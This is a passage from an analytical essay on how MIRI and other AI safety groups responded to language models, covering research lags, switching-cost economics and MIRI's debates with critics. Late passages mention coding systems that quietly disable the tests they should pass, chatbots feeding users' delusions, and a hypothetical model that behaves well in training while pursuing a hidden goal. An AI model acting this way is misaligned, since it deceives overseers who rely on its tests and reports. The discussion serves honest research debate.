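The problem looks like execution more than choice of subject. By MIRI's own account, its main constraint was a shortage of people who could run projects without constant supervision, and the prize was partly a way to find such a person. The idea was timely. In January 2022 Google researchers showed that large language models solved more problems when prompted to write out their reasoning, which later models such as o1 do routinely. Others got models to produce readable reasoning without a library of hand-annotated stories.

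The project also shows why a first attempt is a poor measure of an organisation's direction. The prize money was about a fifth of MIRI's typical annual spending, but most of it depended on stories that nobody delivered. For 2021 and 2022, MIRI lists its main activities as looking for more promising plans, supporting its older research on a smaller scale, talking to other researchers and writing up its views. Its agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI didn't try to expand it. MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021) announced the prize alongside a series of nearly unedited conversations between Yudkowsky, Christiano, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and others. Arguing with people who disagreed was a sensible use of time while MIRI had no plan, but it wasn't a move into language-model research.

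### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI changed course more fully in 2023, when it made policy its first priority, public communication in support of policy its second, and research its third. Its January 2024 strategy update gives several reasons. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, and those staff came to think it more plausible that developers could build a catastrophically dangerous AI with few or no new algorithms. Policymakers and the public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would solve the technical problem in time and more hopeful about an international agreement to halt AI progress.

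MIRI could have learned from language models and still decided not to study them, though critics sometimes treat that decision as a refusal to learn. Evidence about how general AI will arrive doesn't have to make every kind of research on it look better. Suppose, with invented figures, that MIRI had given technical research a 5 percent chance of preventing disaster and an international halt a 1 percent chance. If more capable models leave less time for research, the first figure might fall to 2 percent. If politicians turn out to be more willing to listen than MIRI expected, the second might rise to 3 percent. MIRI should then move to policy, even though it now considers language models more important.

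In the earlier worked example, a higher probability that general AI would come from large trained networks favoured work on current systems, because that work was worth 6 units if general AI did come from such networks. MIRI came to accept something close to the higher probability, but it thought the work was worth less than 6 units because most researchers were avoiding the hardest parts of the problem or assuming them away. Someone who finds that too pessimistic, perhaps because of InstructGPT, disagrees with MIRI about the value of the research. MIRI could be wrong about that and still have responded to the evidence promptly.

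MIRI came to expect general AI sooner. In 2017 its staff had given a medium-to-high probability that general AI would not exist by 2035. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was nine years, or about 2032. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI recorded her dissent from the new strategy in the update. She supported some short-term policy work but thought that MIRI had a greater advantage in research, and wanted it to hire more people to do experiments.

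This change again reached public statements, formal strategy and staffing at different times. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. The formal strategy update followed ten months later. Staffing took longer still. At the end of 2024 a member of the communications team said that much of the past year's effort had gone into "revving up", which included hiring, creating new teams and moving to a larger office.

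### The lags compared

| Group | Evidence | Response | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-2, February 2019 | Preference learning on GPT-2 (Ziegler and colleagues), September 2019 | 7 months |
| OpenAI | GPT-3, May 2020 | InstructGPT paper (Ouyang and colleagues), March 2022 | 22 months |
| DeepMind | GPT-3, May 2020 | Paper on language agents (Kenton and colleagues), March 2021 | 10 months |
| DeepMind | GPT-3, May 2020 | Tests of a large chatbot, February 2022 | 21 months |
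| MIRI | GPT-3, May 2020 | Visible Thoughts, private attempt, mid-2021 | About 13 months |
| MIRI | GPT-3, May 2020 | Visible Thoughts, public prize, November 2021 | 18 months |
| MIRI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Strategy update putting policy first, January 2024 | 14 months |

The rows measure different things, so the groups can't be ranked by the last column. OpenAI's seven months end with a completed experiment, DeepMind's ten with an argument for doing experiments, and MIRI's thirteen with an attempt that produced no result. If every lag is measured from GPT-2, DeepMind's lag to its first entry becomes 25 months and MIRI's about 28. OpenAI was clearly the fastest, but it also had the model first and a method that needed little change.

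The table also leaves out people who never responded, such as a university researcher who kept studying simulated agents until 2023, because there is no date to enter for them.

### The field as a whole

Bibliographic studies, which count and classify publications, could in principle fill that gap. For *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Jan Kirchner, Logan Smith and colleagues used an algorithm to group similar papers and forum posts. They found that the field was growing quickly and that several subfields were emerging in parallel. Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released an earlier database in December 2020, but that was only seven months after GPT-3, too early to show much of a response.

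Growth in a field makes such counts hard to interpret. Suppose a field published 100 papers in 2018, including 5 on language models, and 300 in 2022, including 150 on language models. The share on language models would have risen from 5 to 50 percent, but the number of papers on everything else would also have risen, from 95 to 150. Newcomers could account for the whole change while every established researcher carried on as before. The rise in share would therefore be evidence that the field was changing, but not that its older members had changed their minds.

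The leading figures in deep-RL safety were among the first to study the safety of language models. Christiano co-authored the 2017 experiments with games, the 2019 experiments on GPT-2, the 2020 work on summaries and the InstructGPT paper. Leike, Irving and Everitt also moved from agents to language within a few years. Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* describes a similar path for Anthropic's founders, some of whom had worked on *Concrete Problems* or the original preference-learning research. This history is hard to reconcile with the claim that the whole programme was unable to move beyond games.

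However, these names come from the papers of people who did switch, which biases the sample. A fair study would start with everyone who published on agent foundations or deep-RL safety between 2015 and 2018 and record when, if ever, each person first worked on language models. It would also need to follow people who left research, since a field can appear to adapt quickly when those who couldn't change subject stop publishing.

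## How much delay was justified

A group can switch too quickly, since one that changed subject at every piece of news would spend most of its time retraining. People who kept working on theory or simulated agents after GPT-3 can say that switching would have taken a lot of time and effort, or that others had already moved to language models. MIRI can also argue that its case for AI risk never depended on how anyone would build the AI. Each of these defences may excuse some delay. But a defence that would excuse any delay can't help anyone judge a group's record, so it helps to ask what observation would have counted against each one.

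### What a switching cost can excuse

Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, studied a similar problem for firms deciding when to enter or leave a market if the price of their product changes randomly. Suppose a unit costs $10 to make, and entering the market costs $20 for each unit of yearly output, on which the interest is $1 a year. In Dixit's model, the firm waits for a price higher than $11, the production cost plus interest, before it enters. Once it has entered, it keeps producing at some prices below $10. It waits in both cases because the price may soon reverse. If it had just entered, it would have spent the $20 for nothing, and if it had just left, it would have to spend it again to return.

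When the price is between the two triggers, the firm should keep doing what it is already doing. Economists call this hysteresis, and Dixit found that it was significant even when the costs of entry were small. Three years later, in *Investment and Hysteresis*, Dixit (1992) wrote more generally that in an uncertain environment "a great deal of inertia is optimal".

For a research group, q, the probability that general AI will come from large trained networks, corresponds to the price. In the earlier worked example, work on current systems becomes more valuable than theory once q passes about 0.615. If switching takes a lot of time and effort, a theory group should wait until q is somewhat higher than that before switching, and a group working on current systems should wait until q is somewhat lower. Two groups could therefore have held the same beliefs in 2020, worked on different things,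 and both been right not to switch. An outsider can't conclude that a theory group overlooked the new evidence just because it kept working on theory.

How far q should rise before the group switches depends on what it expects to learn. Suppose the group would lose 3 units by switching from theory to current systems and another 3 by switching back. At q = 0.66, work on current systems is worth 0.58 units a year more than theory, so over ten years the group would gain nearly twice what it lost by switching. It may still do better to wait a year. Waiting gives up 0.58 units, but if what the group learns that year makes theory the better choice again, it avoids losing 6 units by switching twice. Waiting is better if the chance of such a reversal is more than about 10 percent.

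After GPT-3, the group in the example had reached q = 0.79. Theory was then worth 2.89 units a year and work on current systems 5.16, so switching gained about 2.3 units a year, enough to offset the loss from switching in about 1.3 years. To justify waiting another year, the group would have needed at least a 38 percent chance that the year's news would make theory the better choice again. The chance could be that high only if the year was likely to settle much of the question. It is hard to see what news a theorist in the summer of 2020 could have been waiting for that would settle so much.

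A longer delay therefore needs another reason, or a much larger loss of output from switching. With ten years of work ahead, a researcher would have to lose more than 22.7 units, which is over four years' output from the new work. A mathematician who had never trained a neural network might lose about that much. A researcher in deep-RL safety would not, since OpenAI's team needed only modest changes to get from video clips to text. The difficulty of switching is a much better defence for people in agent foundations than for those who kept studying simulated agents.

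The years a theorist has already spent on a subject shouldn't affect the decision to switch, because they are gone either way. Unfinished work should count only for what finishing it would still produce. Someone six months from a result worth 4 units should finish it, because six months of work on current systems would produce about 2.6. That justifies a delay of six months, but not starting another theory project.

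A research group can also move gradually, unlike the firm in Dixit's model, which is either in the market or out of it. The group can ask two of its twenty members to try something new, which uses few resources and shows how hard a full move would be. Uncertainty is a good reason to put off moving everyone, but it makes small experiments more valuable. MIRI's Visible Thoughts project was roughly this kind of trial.

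Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, questioned whether research follows Dixit's rule. She considered a firm that pays to run a laboratory without knowing when it will make a discovery. Once it does, the firm sells the patent at the going price, which moves at random. If the laboratory costs $1 million a year and takes five years on average to make the discovery, it breaks even when the patent is worth $5 million. Weeds found that when set-up costs are small and discovery is likely to come quickly, the firm should sometimes stop while it still expects a profit, because a discovery made when the patent is worth $6 million gives up the chance to make it later, when the patent might be worth $12 million.

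This is a weak reason for theorists to have quit early, because nobody sells a theorem once and for all, and MIRI's result on logical induction will still be available if people find a use for it. Weeds also showed that her model approaches Dixit's as the expected speed of discovery falls towards zero, and agent foundations was slow work. Dixit's rule is probably the better guide for MIRI's theorists, although Weeds's result shows that it doesn't hold for all research.

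If people with the same training moved to language models and soon did good work, the move was easier than this defence requires. Some did, including Evan Hubinger and Buck Shlegeris after they left MIRI. They may have been the ones who found the move easiest, so their success doesn't show how hard it would have been for their colleagues. But it does show that a background at MIRI didn't make the move impractical for everyone.

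### Staying because others had moved

By the time GPT-3 appeared, OpenAI's safety researchers had been applying preference learning to language models for at least eight months. A theorist could reasonably have asked how much another group working on this would add.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a second group doing the same kind of work adds only half as much as the first. At q = 0.79, the only group doing theory would then add 2.89 units a year by staying and 2.58 by switching to current systems. On these figures, the theorists should stay until q reaches about 0.82, even if switching takes no time or effort. They could therefore have interpreted the evidence from GPT-3 correctly and still been right to continue with theory.

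This conclusion depends on how quickly returns diminish. At q = 0.79, the theorists should stay only if a newcomer would add less than 56 percent of what the first group adds. In 2020 a second group could probably have added nearly as much as the first, because so many questions were open. OpenAI had a small team working on one method, DeepMind had not yet published its paper on language agents, and few people outside the large laboratories had studied the safety of these models. By 2023 OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood were all working on language models, and one more group would have added less. So the defence was a rather poor reason for staying with theory in 2020, when the evidence had just changed, but a fairly good one a few years later.

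MIRI still tells donors that it favors neglected ideas. In the comments on its 2025 fundraising appeal, an employee wrote that donations pay for experiments with "a lean toward the sorts of things that no one else is trying", and that many of these will fail. But an idea may be neglected because others have overlooked it or because they have good grounds to think it hopeless. A donor can't tell which from the lack of competitors alone, and so also needs some evidence about the chance of success.

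Theorists can also argue that they are better at theory. If a mathematician is half as productive as an engineer when working on current systems, the calculation gives the same result as for a late arrival, and staying in theory is again the better choice. MIRI's failed 2016 machine-learning agenda, led by a researcher who strongly preferred theory, is some evidence that this constraint was real.

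However, comparative advantage is a reason for a particular person to stay, and an organisation can hire different people. MIRI was recruiting engineers for its 2017 programme until shortly before it abandoned that programme, so it was not limited to what its mathematicians did best. The defence supports keeping a small theory team at about its existing size, as MIRI did after 2020, but it doesn't support any particular use of the rest of the budget. For deep-RL safety researchers, comparative advantage was a reason to move to the new work, which required exactly their experience with preference learning and reward hacking.

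The case for variety would have failed if several other groups had taken up the same theory. It would also fail if the theory had no value for trained networks. The example assumes that a year of theory is worth 1 unit if general AI comes from such networks. If it is worth nothing in that case, staying with theory at q = 0.79 brings only 2.1 units, and even someone who arrives late does better working on current systems. Defenders of agent foundations therefore need to show that it has been of some use for the networks people built.

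The employee answers that many of the team's ideas have become "foundational to discussions of agency" in AI more widely. That is some evidence of their value, but people can discuss an idea for years without using it. A finding about a real language model would be better evidence, if researchers would probably have missed it without the theory.

### Whether it matters how people build AI

MIRI itself has defended its conclusions more than its timetable. The same employee thought the choice between deep learning and symbolic AI had never been crucial to MIRI's case, and drew a comparison with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. A spectator can't predict Stockfish's moves but can confidently predict that it will win. Similarly, Yudkowsky could be wrong about deep learning and still be right that people would lose control of a sufficiently powerful machine.

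In conversations MIRI published in late 2021, after GPT-3's release, Yudkowsky still doubted that simply adding layers to systems like GPT-3 would be the first path to general AI. He contrasted GPT-3 with more complex DeepMind systems such as MuZero, which learned chess, Go and Atari games without being told the rules. This view makes his lack of interest in studying language models easier to understand. But MuZero is also a trained neural network, so someone who expected general AI to look like it had good reason to work on networks trained by reward, and no special reason to prefer the theory of ideal reasoners.

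The best-known attack on MIRI's defence is Clara Collier's *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review in *Asterisk* magazine of Yudkowsky and Soares's new book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth. Collier complained that the technology had changed completely since 2008 while Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusions had not changed. She takes the possibility of superintelligence seriously, is not a sceptic about AI risk in general, and credits Yudkowsky with admitting that he had been wrong about neural networks.

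Collier's main example is the book's claim that developers grow modern AI systems rather than craft them. The book argues that because training shapes a network in ways its developers don't understand, nobody can put the right values in by hand, and the system will end up with strange ones. Yet Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he expected programmers to craft AI line by line. Collier asked why the book says so much about the method if it makes no difference. If it does, readers should also hear about features of the method that might reduce the danger. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of human values. Developers have also largely stopped the open hostility of chatbots like Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing that tried to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier concluded that the book's thesis seemed "selectively permeable to evidence".

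A MIRI researcher replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the book's initials). The researcher agreed that the central argument doesn't depend on any particular design but gave practical reasons for describing current systems anyway: general readers know about ChatGPT, and the details show both how little developers understand about what they build and what tools they have for controlling it. The researcher also denied that anyone had solved alignment for present models, citing chatbots that feed users' delusions and coding systems that quietly disable the tests they are supposed to pass.

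The reply also gives some evidence that MIRI's argument has changed. Yudkowsky used to warn that an AI might end up with nearly the right values and still ruin the future, for example by caring about love and happiness but not about music or freedom. According to the researcher, Yudkowsky said in 2025 that the book puts little weight on this scenario because current methods are too crude to produce such a near miss. He now expects training to get some values roughly right in familiar situations and badly wrong elsewhere.

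His overall outlook had changed too. In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he called the arrival of AI through deep learning "a huge update against alignment success", because deep learning is so opaque. He considered language models a small update in the other direction, since people might find a way to make readable sentences an essential part of how an AI thinks. On this account, he was pessimistic about hand-built AI and became more pessimistic about trained networks. Because he already thought disaster was likely, a reader who looks only at his conclusion will miss this change.

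An update like this is genuine only if learning the opposite would have lowered the estimate. Suppose a person in 2010 put the chance of disaster at 80 percent and thought AI was equally likely to be opaque or understandable. If learning that AI is opaque raises the estimate to 95 percent, learning that it is understandable should have lowered it to 65, because the two have to average 80. Someone who would have said 95 percent in either case isn't responding to the evidence.

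MIRI does fairly well on this test. Soares had named opacity as the problem in 2018, before GPT-2, and MIRI had built its largest programme around avoiding it. So MIRI didn't invent this concern about deep learning afterwards to protect its conclusion. Collier is wrong if she means the evidence changed nothing. Her objection to the authors' near-certainty is stronger, since the less alarming facts about present systems ought to make them a little less certain.

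Much of their disagreement is about how far lessons from today's models will apply to later ones. Collier wrote that if AI improves gradually, researchers will have more than one chance to get alignment right. The MIRI researcher compared superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth, which engineers would get only one attempt to deflect, even after learning a great deal from ordinary spacecraft. In a comment on the reply, Collier conceded that her review had used too extreme a version of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. She still thought the book's case required a sharp break between the first dangerous system and everything before it. Without one, she said, the authors might show that disaster was possible or even unacceptably likely, but not that it was certain.

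The researcher guesses that Yudkowsky considers current alignment work insufficient, not irrelevant. Insufficient work can still be the most useful work available, so MIRI's defence that deep learning made things worse supports its warning about AI much better than its choice of research. If trained networks bring an extra danger because training sets their aims in ways nobody understands, somebody needed to study that danger as soon as it became clear that general AI would probably come from such networks. Agent foundations dealt mainly with older problems, such as whether a machine that improves its own reasoning will keep its goals. The more seriously people take MIRI's defence, the less reason they have to excuse a slow change of subject.

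One piece of evidence against MIRI's conclusion itself would be a safety method that developers devised for a weak model and that kept working, without repeated repairs, through several generations of much stronger ones. The employee wrote that deception, hacking and other misbehaviour in current systems are bearing out MIRI's predictions. Citing this misbehaviour is fair only if MIRI would also have accepted years of good behaviour as evidence against them.

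### What language models' grasp of values showed

Matthew Barnett had made a more specific version of Collier's complaint in October 2023, in the post Yudkowsky was commenting on. Barnett distinguished three things that people often confuse: an AI understanding what humans value, people being able to get from it a usable statement of those values that tells them how good or bad any outcome is, and the AI caring about acting on those values. He accepted that MIRI had always expected a very intelligent machine to understand human values, and had always thought it would be hard to make it care. But he claimed that MIRI had also expected it to be hard to get a usable statement of those values, and that GPT-4 had made this look much easier.

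GPT-4 gave sensible answers to most moral questions, and usually did what people meant when their instructions were incomplete. Barnett compared this with a 2017 talk by Soares about a scene in Disney's *Fantasia*. In the scene, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Soares called this fairly realistic for a fictional picture of AI, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. In 2016, Soares had written that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task". Barnett thought developers could soon ask a successor to GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's.

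Yudkowsky replied that at no point since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part was getting those values into the machine's own preferences, and that the complexity of human values made this harder because a complicated target leaves more room for error. Barnett answered that he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting. Another participant made the objection more precise, saying that the surprise was how much machines had understood so long before reaching superintelligence, and that nobody disputed what a superintelligence would understand.

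Dated documents support part of each account. In the 2017 version of its technical agenda, quoted in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, MIRI warned that a system able to work out its makers' intentions would not necessarily pursue them. So MIRI distinguished understanding human intentions from caring about them well before GPT-4. In the same passage, MIRI called it implausible to write out people's full intentions for a machine, and proposed that machines learn them from data. Soares's progress scores also listed value specification as a separate research area, in which MIRI achieved little. MIRI therefore did treat Barnett's middle step as an unsolved problem, although it probably never considered that problem the largest one.

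Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained why caring should be harder to train than understanding. Training tends to correct false beliefs about chemistry or psychology because they lead to bad predictions. In his words, reality "bites back". But a machine with the wrong preferences can predict just as well as one with the right ones. A sceptical reader answered that developers choose what training punishes, and can punish bad behaviour as readily as bad predictions. MIRI's side replied with the example of a machine that people train to produce diamonds but whose actual goal is to calculate digits of π. If it believes that making diamonds for now will help it reach that goal, it behaves exactly as its trainers wish, and they have nothing to punish. The example shows that good behaviour in training doesn't prove good aims, but it doesn't show how often training produces such a machine. People can investigate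 that only by studying trained systems.

Barnett could be largely right that an important obstacle has mostly gone, even if MIRI is also largely right that the outlook is still terrible. As an example with invented figures, suppose that success requires people first to specify the right values, which has a 40 percent chance of working, and then to make the AI care about them, which has a 5 percent chance. The overall chance of success is 2 percent. If language models raise the chance of the first step to 90 percent, the overall chance rises only to 4.5 percent.

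The same figures also imply that progress on making AI systems care became more than twice as valuable, a conclusion neither side drew. Before the change, raising the second chance from 5 to 6 percent would have added 0.4 percentage points to the overall chance of success. Afterwards it adds 0.9, because the progress is less likely to be wasted by failure at the other step. If MIRI was right about which step was hard, it had reason to work harder on that step after language models made the other one easier, and to use those models in the work.

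Bensinger said GPT-4 would be a major reason for optimism if someone found a concrete way to use its command of language to make a superintelligence safer. When a critic suggested forcing machines to think in readable text, he replied that MIRI had shown its interest in that kind of research with Visible Thoughts, but that it opened up new directions without solving a major part of the problem. This fits with MIRI regarding language models as slightly good news and giving them one modest project. Vojta Kovarik, another participant who shared MIRI's view, offered a more precise test. Kovarik would be more optimistic if developers could make language models that nobody can trick into breaking their rules, without relying on separate filters to catch bad requests and answers. Researchers can run that test, and having a few like it on record in 2020 would have been very useful.

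### How MIRI's staff judge their own bets

Such tests would also help assess the verdicts MIRI's staff give on their past work. In the 2025 fundraising thread, a potential donor asked which projects had been great successes, how MIRI could tell, and which failures had been justified by what it knew at the time. The employee's personal view was that agent foundations had been a "slam dunk at the time" because of the quality and influence of the team's research. The employee also called the fruitless research push of 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet" because a speculative idea might have been amazing.

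Across these verdicts, good results count in favour of a bet but a lack of results doesn't count against it, so it is hard to think of a result that would have led to an unfavourable verdict. The donor asked a good question about what MIRI knew beforehand, and "had a shot at being amazing" doesn't answer it, because that is also true of bad bets such as lottery tickets.

The dates are also puzzling, because MIRI's official account puts its large, ambitious push between 2017 and 2020 and describes nothing similar in 2021.

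The employee may have misremembered when the 2017 programme took place. If so, "absolutely the right bet" is an insider's defence of a choice with a weak public justification, and the work lasted about twice as long as the comment implies. If the employee meant a different project, MIRI made another large bet at about the time GPT-3 appeared, and its published history omits the decision most useful for judging how it responded.
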